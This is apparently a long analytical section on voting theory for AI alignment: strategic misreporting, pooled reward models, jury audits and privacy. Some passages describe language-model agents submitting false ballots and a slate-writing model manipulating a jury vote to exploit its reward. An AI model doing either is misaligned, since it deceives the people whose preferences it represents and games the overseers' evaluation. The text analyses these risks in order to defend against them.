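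Participants who answer strategically would also have to produce the right weights. In the blasphemy example, the average traditionalist gives care a weight of 0.5 and ranks the harshest answer just above the proportionate one. To reverse that order without changing any other weight, the traditionalist would have to answer the comparisons like someone whose weight on care is above 0.8. This requires knowing how the basis functions rate the answers. The false weight would then affect the juror's ballot on every later question, including those where truthful answers would have served the traditionalist better.

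For decisions between two options, misreporting doesn't help even a participant who knows everything. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a system that uses each person's reported weights to cast that person's vote on many two-option decisions. They prove that honest reporting is best under any rule in which an extra vote never hurts an option. With honest weights, every vote already goes to the option the person prefers, so a false report can only switch some votes to the option they like less.

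This is consistent with the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which applies only when there are at least three candidates. An operator could limit every slate to two answers, but whoever picked the two would have great influence over the result. In the 30-seat example, P beats T but loses to C. Holding a series of two-way votes among all three answers wouldn't avoid the theorem, because the series as a whole is a voting rule for three candidates.

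Another advantage of separate jurors over a pooled reward model is that they give people less reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that people benefit from overstating the strength of a preference under pooled training if their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The traditionalist who would honestly choose the harshest answer over the proportionate one 65 percent of the time can choose it every time, which pulls the pooled model further in that direction. With a separate juror, exaggerating all preferences in proportion scales up the juror's weights but doesn't change its ballot.

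### Averaging false weights

Participants have more to gain from misreporting if the operator averages everyone's weights instead of holding a vote. Feffer and colleagues analyse this as a game between a majority and a minority. Each group reports a weight vector of length 1, which may be false, and tries to bring the direction of the average as close as possible to that of its true weights. A *pure equilibrium* is a pair of fixed reports where neither group could do better by changing only its own.

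Whatever the minority reports, the majority can always choose a report that makes the average point exactly along its own true weights. Suppose the minority is 30 percent of the population and its true weights are 60 degrees from the majority's. If everyone is honest, it wins 28 percent of disputes. At equilibrium, the minority exaggerates by reporting weights at 90 degrees to the majority's true ones. The majority responds by reporting weights about 25 degrees away from its true ones on the opposite side. With the majority's true weights along the horizontal axis, the average is

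0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) ≈ (0.63, 0).

The two exaggerations cancel, and the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a pure equilibrium exists.

If the minority's share is *a*, the most it can turn the average away from the majority's report is arcsin(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which gives the 25 degrees in the example. A pure equilibrium exists exactly when the angle between the groups' true weights is less than

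180° − arcsin(*a*/(1 − *a*)).

The limit is about 155 degrees for a 30 percent minority and 125 degrees for a 45 percent minority. Beyond it, the majority has to tilt its report so far that the minority does better by pulling from the other side. The majority must then tilt back, and the reports never settle. Averaging is therefore unstable when two groups are close in size and have nearly opposite values, which is when people might especially want a compromise.

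Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group can misreport strategically without coordinating if they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. But one person in a large population barely moves the average, so most people may not bother to work out the best false report. An advocacy group that can tell thousands of members how to answer seems a more realistic threat.

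### The price of making honesty the best policy

A developer could instead train a model in a way that gives people no reason to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows why existing methods fail to do this. Suppose a model must choose between answer *a*, rated (½, ½) on two qualities, and answer *b*, rated (¾, 0), for two people whose true weights on those qualities are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both report honestly, *a* has the higher total score, 1 against ¾. If the first person reports (1, −1), the reported weights add up to (1, 0), so *b* wins by ¾ to ½. The first person's true score then rises from ½ to ¾, while the second person's falls from ½ to 0.

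Under one existing method, a single strategic person can provably make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences, but this protection can greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the highest possible average welfare, or a thirtieth for 30 people. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to show that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed answers. Everyone else may oppose that person's choice, and both fixed answers may be nearly worthless to everyone. Real preferences may be far from this worst case, but a developer would need evidence before relying on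 that.

One proposed compromise allows a small incentive to lie. The method fits each person's weights separately, calculates a margin of error around them, and takes the median of each weight across people. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per person, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), provided that the comparisons cover the possible policies well. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per person therefore roughly halves this limit.

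These guarantees need assumptions that a divided jury may not satisfy. The available policies must allow every combination of average feature values within a box-shaped range, and a slate of ten written answers doesn't. The welfare guarantee also requires the median weights to approach the average as more people take part. If the jury consists of two camps of unequal size, and the members of each camp share the same weights, the median stays at the majority's weights and never approaches the average.

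Random dictatorship is strategyproof without those assumptions. But Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its welfare loss has no upper limit. The worst case occurs when a few people feel strongly about something and the great majority weakly prefer the opposite. The method then usually follows the majority, which harms the few much more than it benefits the majority.

The loss was limited in the four datasets of real choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, the Moral Machine and responses from language models (2,387 annotators). In the kidney and food data, people differed mainly in how strongly they held their preferences, not in which option they preferred. However, the calculations compare strengths of preference between people, which fitted weights may not measure reliably. They also treat the recorded choices as true preferences,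 so they don't show how people would answer if they were trying to influence the result.

### Language models that vote strategically

A fitted juror model can't vote strategically by itself, because it only sorts the candidates by score. A language-model agent that ranks candidates for someone, like those on the HABERMOLT platform, could notice that a false ranking would get its user a better result. Some users might want their agents to submit such rankings. But if only the more capable agents could find them, their users would have more influence than others with the same number of votes.

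*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* presents a benchmark for measuring how well language models vote strategically. Each test election has five voters and three to five candidates, and uses plurality, Borda, approval voting, IRV or Copeland. The model gets one voter's true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program called an oracle then tries every ballot the model could have submitted. Five candidates can be ranked in only 120 ways, so the oracle can determine exactly whether a false ballot would help and which would help most.

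In exactly half of the benchmark's 600 elections, a model can get a better result by submitting a false ballot. The benchmark can therefore measure how often a model finds such a ballot and how often it submits a false one when it has nothing to gain. Each of four prompts gives the model a different instruction: to vote sincerely, to get the best result it can, to remember the importance of honest voting, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

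The paper gives no results for language models, but it does give a baseline for random voting. A voter choosing valid ballots at random would find a profitable misreport in 22 percent of the elections that have one, and would submit a false ballot in 93 percent of those that don't. The random success rate ranges from 13 percent under Borda to 30 percent under IRV, so a model that succeeded 30 percent of the time under IRV would do no better than chance.

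Even a model that does well on the benchmark would do so under unusually favourable conditions, because it sees every other ballot before it votes. An operator can make manipulation harder by collecting the agents' rankings separately and not showing them the other ballots. Not naming the voting rule also helps, though an agent might still guess it. Agents that share an underlying model may reason alike, so several could make the same strategic change without communicating. The benchmark would miss this because it tests only one strategic voter at a time.

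### Controlling the slate

The model that writes the slate can affect the result without voting. In the 30-seat example, it can leave out C to elect P under all five rules, or leave out P to elect C. It can also add copies of answers, which affect plurality and Borda, or add new answers that divide the jury differently.

Suppose the model favours T and adds an extreme answer X. Nine of P's 11 supporters like X even better than P, but everyone else ranks it last:

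| Seats | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | T | C | P | X |
| 9 | X | P | C | T |
| 6 | C | P | T | X |
| 2 | P | C | T | X |

Under IRV, P drops out first and its two ballots go to C. C then has eight ballots to X's nine, so C drops out next and all eight go to T. T beats X by 21 to 9, even though 17 jurors still prefer both P and C to T. Independence of clones doesn't prevent this result, because X isn't a clone of any other answer. Borda, Copeland and Schulze still elect C.

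To plan this, the model would need to predict fairly well how the jurors will vote. It could learn to do this if the developer lets it query the juror models or trains it on which answers win. Such training could also lead the model to produce slates that exploit the jury without planning to, because those slates received higher rewards.

Freedman argues that a jury limits this danger, because the model can only propose answers and must satisfy many reward models instead of one. If the jurors are diverse enough, a flaw in one should matter less. Her experiments don't test this, because they include no model trained to win the jury's vote and no comparison with a model trained to exploit a single reward model.

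The benefit may be smaller than she suggests, for two reasons. The model has to satisfy only enough jurors to win, which can be very few under plurality. With ten answers and 30 jurors, four first choices are enough if no other answer has more than three. Fitted jurors also share basis functions, so a flaw in those functions can affect nearly all the jurors at once. One way to test the benefit would be to train one model against a jury and another against a pooled reward model, both fitted to the same people's preferences, and then ask those people to judge the resulting answers.

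An operator can have several models or people add answers to the slate independently. No single writer could then keep an answer off the slate, though any of them could still add one like X. Such an answer would be harder to design if the writers couldn't see the juror models.

### Limiting the operator's choices

The operator can influence the result more than participants or models can. Freedman calls the jury, the slate and the voting rule transparent "control surfaces" that operators can adjust, and she considers this a strength of the system. Being able to adjust them helps when a community wants to correct an unfair procedure, but an operator who sees the ballots before choosing the settings can use them to get a preferred answer. In the 30-seat example, the five rules elect three different answers, so the operator could get T, P or C without altering any ballots, then defend the chosen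 rule as a respectable method.

Redrawing the jury gives an operator even more control over the result. In Freedman's experiment on women's rights, the mixed jury elected response 6, the religious refusal, in 67 percent of draws under IRV and response 8, the qualified yes, in 66 percent under Copeland. An operator who chose the rule that favoured their preferred answer and discarded unwelcome draws could get either answer within three draws about 96 percent of the time. The discarded juries would look as properly drawn as the one the operator kept.

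Human voters can sometimes respond when a chair picks a voting rule to get a particular result. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the example of the Roman senator Pliny, who demanded a plurality vote that would have chosen his option, *a*. This gave those who preferred *c* a reason to vote for *b* instead. Participants in a simulated jury cannot respond this way if the operator chooses the rule after fitting their models, and they may not know that a vote is taking place.

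As a safeguard, the operator can commit, before anyone sees a ballot, to the voting rule, the number of seats for each group, the method of drawing jurors and the procedure for writing the slate. The commitment must also cover how ties are broken, since whoever breaks a three-way tie picks the winner. For the random draw, the operator could agree to use numbers from a future public lottery.

An operator can also encourage honest reports by committing to the selection probabilities in advance. Random dictatorship is strategyproof only if each person's chance of selection doesn't depend on what that person reports. If an operator lowered the chances of people with extreme weights after seeing the reports, participants would have a reason to appear moderate.

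The operator has to commit to a voting rule before they can predict the vote. Juror models are cheap to run, so an operator who already has the models and the slate can try all five rules privately, then announce a "commitment" to the one that gives the desired result. Using one rule for a whole class of questions helps, because a rule that favours the operator's side on one question may work against it on the next.

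Announcing the rule early gives participants some of the information they need to manipulate it. This risk seems acceptable, because they would still have to predict the slate and the other ballots, while an operator who is free to choose the rule already has both. An operator may later have good reason to change a rule that works badly. The change could apply only to questions not yet put to the jury, and it could require approval from people other than the operator. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that such design choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, and they leave open who should make them.

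## Auditing an explicit vote

An auditor of a simulated jury can read every ballot and repeat the count. A pooled reward model also combines many people's preferences into one ranking, but it produces no ballots to inspect.

### Pooled training as a hidden Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled training orders answers as a Borda count would. Developers did not set out to use this rule. It follows from fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to comparisons by people who disagree. (*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) traces the link to work from 2009.)

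Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of comparisons between *a* and *b* in which people pick *a*, let *r*(*a*) be the score the model gives *a*, and let σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The best-fitting scores satisfy, for every answer *a*,

Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) = Σ σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) + λ*r*(*a*),

where both sums run over all the other answers and λ is a small penalty on large scores. The left side is *a*'s Borda total divided by the number of people. Apart from a constant, the right side is the same increasing function of *r*(*a*) for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda total therefore gets a higher score.

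Suppose the 30 people in the running example compare every pair of answers. Of these people, 13 rank the answers T, C, P, 11 rank them P, C, T, and 6 rank them C, P, T. If we ignore the penalty and set T's score to 0, the pooled model gives P about 0.09 and C about 0.45. These scores put the answers in the order C, P, T, which is also their Borda order, with totals of 36, 28 and 26.

The scores don't reveal the camps behind them. Consider a different group of 30:

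| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | T | C | P |
| 2 | T | P | C |
| 4 | P | C | T |
| 5 | P | T | C |
| 8 | C | P | T |
| 5 | C | T | P |

For every pair of answers, the same number of people prefer each one as before, so the pooled model learns the same scores, and nobody could tell from it which of the two groups had trained it. But C now has the most first choices, 13, and wins under plurality and IRV as well.

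The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model free to give each answer any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. *Aggregation* warns that developers may collect more comparisons of some kinds of answer than others, and that different annotators may judge different pairs. Either can change the implicit rule. For example, if 16 people rank T > C > P, 11 rank P > C > T, and 3 rank C > P > T, then C beats T by 33 Borda points to 32, and the pooled model also puts C first. But if people compare T with C twice as often as any other pair, the model puts T first, even though no one's ranking has changed. A developer may never notice that the sampling decided the result.

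Pooling can also go wrong when a few people care far more than the rest. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money. Pooled training ranks answers correctly by average benefit if disagreement adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition because opinions about the grant vary much more than opinions about ordinary advice.

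A developer can keep some trace of disagreement without holding a vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Raters judged helpfulness in half of the training data and harmlessness in the other half. The answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores when a model learned from the helpfulness data alone, 77 percent for harmlessness alone, and 53 percent for the two combined. The drop showed that the combined data held conflicting judgements, although the model had no labels showing which half each comparison came from. Such a drop can warn a developer about disagreement, but it doesn't identify the people on each side.

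### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everybody prefers one answer to another, Borda never ranks the second above the first. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that pooled training can violate this requirement, called *Pareto optimality*, when the model's score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Pooled training meets the requirement when the model can give each answer any score, but a model that must score new answers needs some such restriction on its scores.

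Their proof uses six answers, and an example with specific weights shows the problem. Answers *a*, *b* and *c* have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a nearly identical copy. Sixty percent of people weight the two features (1, 3), and the other 40 percent weight them (−1, 0). The copy of *c* has slightly less of the first feature than *c*, and its second feature is higher by half that amount. For each unit decrease in the first feature, the majority gains −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the minority gains 1. Everyone therefore prefers the copy to *c*, the majority because it has more of the second feature and the minority because it has less of the first.

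The main comparisons, among *a*, *b* and *c*, pull the pooled weights to about (0.27, 0). With those weights, the copy scores 0.27 lower than *c* per unit of change, so the model ranks *c* above the copy. Both groups disagree with this ranking, which results from averaging them together.

The same training can fail *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires a method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, whenever such a ranking exists and the model can express it. Ge and colleagues designed a method that meets both requirements by ranking answers by their head-to-head wins while respecting every unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical and don't show that the method would train a better chatbot. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) has since tested a method that violates the two requirements less often than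 the standard method on synthetic and real preferences, but running it efficiently with many answers remains an open problem.

A jury of fitted models avoids the failure in the six-answer example, even though each juror also uses a weighted sum. The jury's winner doesn't have to score highest under any single set of weights. Under all five voting rules, an answer can't win if every juror ranks the same other answer above it.

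### Falling short of average welfare

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much benefit pooled training can lose. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility available to the average utility the method achieves. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and each person compares answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model, where the parameter β sets how consistently people choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time.

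When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. To see why, suppose that 4.8 percent of people value answer *a* at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values *a* at 0 and all the other answers at 0.02. The few who love *a* almost always choose it, and the many who slightly prefer something else choose almost at random. The two effects cancel, so each answer wins half its comparisons against every other. Answer *a* has an average utility of 0.048 and the others 0.019, but no method can pick it out from the data.

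Without a limit on how far training may move the model, pooled training has a distortion of at most the square of that expression, or about 6.4 at β = 5. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, most comparisons involve a popular answer that the original model almost never writes. The trained model must in effect choose between two other answers, whose scores depend mostly on how each did against the popular one. It picks the answer that a tiny minority loves over one that the large majority mildly likes. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a model whose answers no permitted alternative would beat on average, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the limit.

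These results are evidence against pooled training, but they don't show that a jury vote would raise average welfare. Turning scores into ranked ballots discards the strength of preferences, which random choices partly reveal. In the older theory, where voting rules receive only consistent rankings, Borda and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. Gölz and colleagues consider that theory unreasonably pessimistic, since it also supports using plurality. Still, the better argument for an explicit vote is that people can inspect it and object to it.

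### An audit procedure

Freedman argues that an auditor can see how each juror ranked the candidates and trace how the voting rule turned those rankings into a result. This requires records that the operator must keep from the start. A practical audit could proceed as follows:

1. Save the slate, including answers the operator discarded, with the prompts and model version that produced it.
2. Save the list of available juror models, the method of drawing the jury, the jurors drawn, and their scores and ballots.
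3. Save the announced voting rule and the order for breaking ties, with the date of the announcement.
4. Repeat the count with independently written software.
5. Count the same ballots under other rules, without asking the jurors to vote again.
6. Redraw the jury many times by the original method and record how often the winner survives.
7. Remove one group of jurors at a time, then remove equally many jurors at random for comparison.
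8. Remove one losing answer at a time.
9. Ask some of the people represented to rank the slate themselves, and compare their rankings with their models' ballots.

Steps 5 to 8 take few resources to run and show how much the result depends on choices that could reasonably have been made differently. If no larger pool exists, the auditor can draw 30 ballots from the recorded ones with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. This estimates how much chance in the draw affects the result, but it cannot add the views of people who were never in the pool.

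Redrawing the jury can show that a result is weak even when every rule agrees on it. On women's rights, Freedman's twenty-first-century jury most often elects response 3 under all four of her rules, but response 3 wins in nearly every draw under plurality and in only 55 percent under Borda.

### A sample report

Suppose that the operator of the 30-seat jury announced IRV before the vote, and that the jurors have the age split from the earlier quota example, in which ten of the 15 older jurors rank T first and eight of the 15 younger ones rank P first. The report might contain these findings:

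| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Ballots | 13 rank T, C, P; 11 rank P, C, T; 6 rank C, P, T |
| Announced rule | IRV; no tie arose |
| Count | C drops out with six first choices; P beats T by 17 to 13 |
| Other rules, same ballots | Plurality elects T; Borda, Copeland and Schulze elect C |
| Redrawn juries | P wins outright in 59 percent |
| Without the older jurors | P wins |
| Without the younger jurors | T wins |
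| Without T | C beats P by 19 to 11 |
| Without C | P beats T by 17 to 13 |
| People's own rankings | Not yet collected |

P won under the rule announced in advance, but 19 of the 30 jurors preferred C to P. About four in ten juries drawn from the same ballots would not have elected P outright.

The winners under the other rules also differ in how secure they are. T still wins outright under plurality in 61 percent of redraws, and C still wins in 62 percent under Schulze, 73 percent under Copeland and 83 percent under Borda. Copeland and Schulze differ because in 11 percent of redraws exactly 15 ballots rank T first, and C then wins under Copeland but ties with T under Schulze.

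Without the older jurors, P wins under all five rules, and without the younger ones, T does. C's victories under Borda, Copeland and Schulze therefore depend on both age groups, as one would expect of a compromise. But a result that depends on a small group deserves a closer look. Without C's six supporters, T would win under all five rules, so the accuracy of those six models matters more than that of most others. If the developer prompted all six with the same demographic label, the auditor should check them against the people they simulate before checking the other models.

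### Explaining the result

People affected by a decision may want a reason for it rather than a set of ballots. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) describes several kinds of explanation, including ones that use the margin of victory, calculate how likely a voter is to be decisive, or derive the result from general principles.

If the jury used Copeland, the operator could explain the result from principles in one sentence: C beats each rival head to head, and an answer that does so should win. A supporter of T who accepts that principle has a reason to accept C. An operator who used IRV could not defend P this way and would have to show each round of the count. The explanation also has to match the rule that produced the result, because someone can usually find an attractive principle to justify a result reached by other means.

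Head-to-head results can also explain why an answer won. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) looks for the smallest set of results that guarantees the win. In the 30-seat example, C's wins over T and P are enough under Copeland, regardless of the result between T and P. On a slate of ten, explaining the win of an answer that beat all the others would take at most nine of the 45 results.

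Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters study elections with several winners and explain the results using imaginary money. Every winner costs one unit, voters pay only for winners they approve of, and the supporters of a losing candidate may not have more than one unit left between them. The budgets voters need to meet these conditions show who had more influence.

Suppose 20 of 30 people approve of three similar answers, the other 10 approve only of a fourth, and an operator chooses three answers for a slate. Each answer costs one unit, shared among people who approve of it. If the slate contains two of the similar answers and the fourth, everyone can pay 0.1 units. If it contains all three similar answers, the 20 must pay an average of 0.15 each, while the 10 can have at most 0.1 each left, because with more they could buy the fourth answer. Equal budgets can't meet both conditions, so the operator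 has given the larger group more than its share. In computer experiments, this approach could recover unequal influence where it existed. That supports its use by auditors, though it doesn't show that voters would understand the explanation.

Other researchers have tested explanations on people. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), a survey, reports that explanations based on principles raised participants' satisfaction, and that in one study explanations convinced participants that an allocation was fair. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), some participants saw a simple diagram and a description, about 100 words long, of how a city would choose projects. Others saw a graph of how the benefits would be spread across 200 simulated voters. The graph clearly showed that one method left more people with nothing.

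However, satisfaction is a poor test of an audit, because an explanation that persuades people that a fair result is fair might also persuade them that an unfair one is. A better experiment would give people the records of several votes, some with a planted fault such as a miscounted round or a group of distorted jurors, and measure how many faults they find. Freedman's claim that juries are easier to audit has not been tested this way. She also suggests that an auditor could spot a language model whose answers please a few jurors and neglect the rest. This is plausible because the ballots would show the pattern, but it too is inferred from the design rather than shown by experiment.

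### Checking whether a slate represents people

In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) audited the questions selected for expert panels in deliberative polls. Participants propose the questions, but a panel has time for only a few of them. The audit checks whether the selected questions leave out a group large enough to deserve one.

Under the principle of *justified representation*, a group deserves a question on a slate of *k* questions if it has at least *n*/*k* of the *n* participants. For 300 participants and ten questions, the threshold is 30 people. The slate fails if a rejected question is worth more to each of at least 30 people than any chosen question is to any of them.

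De and colleagues turn this into a score. For each rejected question, their algorithm finds the utility level that maximizes the number of people who value that question above the level and every chosen question at or below it. If the largest such group has *c* members, the slate scores *ck*/*n*. A group of 45 would give 45 × 10/300 = 1.5, and the slate would fail. If the largest group had 18 members, the score would be 0.6, so even groups somewhat smaller than 30 would have no such complaint. The calculation takes time proportional to *mn* log *n* for *m* proposed questions, so an operator can run it on a large poll.

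Few participants give their opinion of every question, so De and colleagues estimate how much they value each one. They compare text embeddings of the questions and assume that people value a question more the closer it is to the one they proposed. They tested the measure of closeness on pairs of questions that people had labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. In comparisons between one pair of each kind, the duplicates scored as closer about 87 percent of the time. This supports using embeddings to measure similarity in meaning, but not the assumption that people value questions similar to their own. Someone who asks why a tax is so high may have little interest in a similar question about why it is so low.

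When De and colleagues applied the audit to past deliberations about democratic reform and generative AI, slates from an optimisation program and language models generally represented participants better than moderators' choices did. Neither automated method was consistently better than the other. The researchers have added the audit to a platform that organisers have used for hundreds of deliberations in more than 50 countries. They haven't shown that participants felt better represented.

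An auditor of a simulated jury could use the juror models' scores to apply the same test to the slate before the vote. On a jury of 30 with a slate of ten, any three like-minded jurors would deserve an answer on the slate. The scores would first have to be comparable between jurors, because the test applies the same utility level to everyone.

Justified representation is only a minimum standard. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that when an organiser selects seven opinions, two very popular ones may satisfy it by themselves, whatever the other five are. Even when a slate includes something for everyone, the vote elects only one answer from it, so passing the test doesn't show that a minority influenced the result.

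### What a correct count can't establish

The count is the easiest part of a simulated jury to audit and probably the least likely to contain an error. A ballot may still misstate the views of the person it represents, and a recount will not reveal this. Only new evidence from that person can, which is why the sample report marks the missing rankings as a gap.

The reasons behind a ballot may be just as hard to check. In Freedman's experiments, an auditor can see that a juror opposed an answer because it scored −2 on equality. An auditor could not get such a reason from learned basis functions, which Freedman acknowledges are not inherently interpretable. A jury built for ordinary use would therefore be harder to audit than the one in her experiments.

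Checking the count also does not check the slate. If a language model never writes the compromise C, the records will show that P won correctly but not that C was missing. An auditor can rerun the prompts to see what else the model might have proposed, but this will not reveal an answer that the model never writes. Chooi and colleagues suggest using a language model before its final training as one fairly neutral source of statements, because such models seem more politically moderate. An independent group could also add its own answers and repeat the vote. If one of those answers won, the original slate had left out something the jurors wanted.

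### Publishing ballots without exposing people

Complete records let anyone check the vote, but they can reveal what individuals believe. Ten answers can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so a ballot may identify its owner even without a name. An acquaintance who knows that someone strongly supports one answer on marriage and detests another might pick out that person's ballot. Fitted weights are even more sensitive, because anyone who has them can use them to predict how the person would vote on new questions.

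Consent alone doesn't make it acceptable to share people's information. *Aggregation* describes Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, under which sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where people gave it, even if they agreed. People who help a chatbot choose better answers probably don't expect an employer to learn how they feel about religion or authority.

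An operator could publish only the number of jurors who prefer each answer to each other answer. These totals are enough to recount a Borda, Copeland or Schulze vote, but not a plurality or IRV vote. Under each of the latter two rules, the two groups of 30 that trained identical pooled models elect different winners. Privacy is therefore one reason to prefer a rule that needs only these totals.

Even these totals can reveal a member's entire ballot if an auditor publishes them with and without a group that contains only that member, because anyone can subtract one set from the other. But small groups are also the ones whose treatment most needs checking. A reasonable compromise is to give the full records to an independent auditor under a duty of confidentiality and publish results only for groups above a minimum size. The public would then have to trust the auditor, which weakens the claim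 that anyone can check the vote.

### When a clear procedure makes a poor jury look fair

In *How representative is it really?*, Redman, who designs and runs citizens' assemblies, responds to critics who say that organisers oversell them as representative. The critics point to small samples, people who decline to take part, and poor coverage of people who belong to several groups at once. A simulated jury can have all of these problems, and adding models enlarges its sample only if they represent additional people.

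Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, makes the harsher argument that such assemblies often work as "consensus machines", which stabilise existing power by turning disagreement into something manageable. An operator could use a simulated jury in the same way by choosing the questions, writing the slate and citing a clean count as proof of public support. Schritt studied assemblies of people, so his evidence doesn't show that this would happen, but a jury of models would make it easier because the models can't walk out, object to the question or complain to a journalist.

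An audit can mislead readers if they take a certified count as approval of the whole process. The report should therefore state who chose the question, how many people the operator invited, how many agreed to have their preferences modelled, and how those who agreed differ from the population. If the operator invited 3,000 people and 90 accepted, the report should give those figures beside the result of the vote rather than in an appendix.
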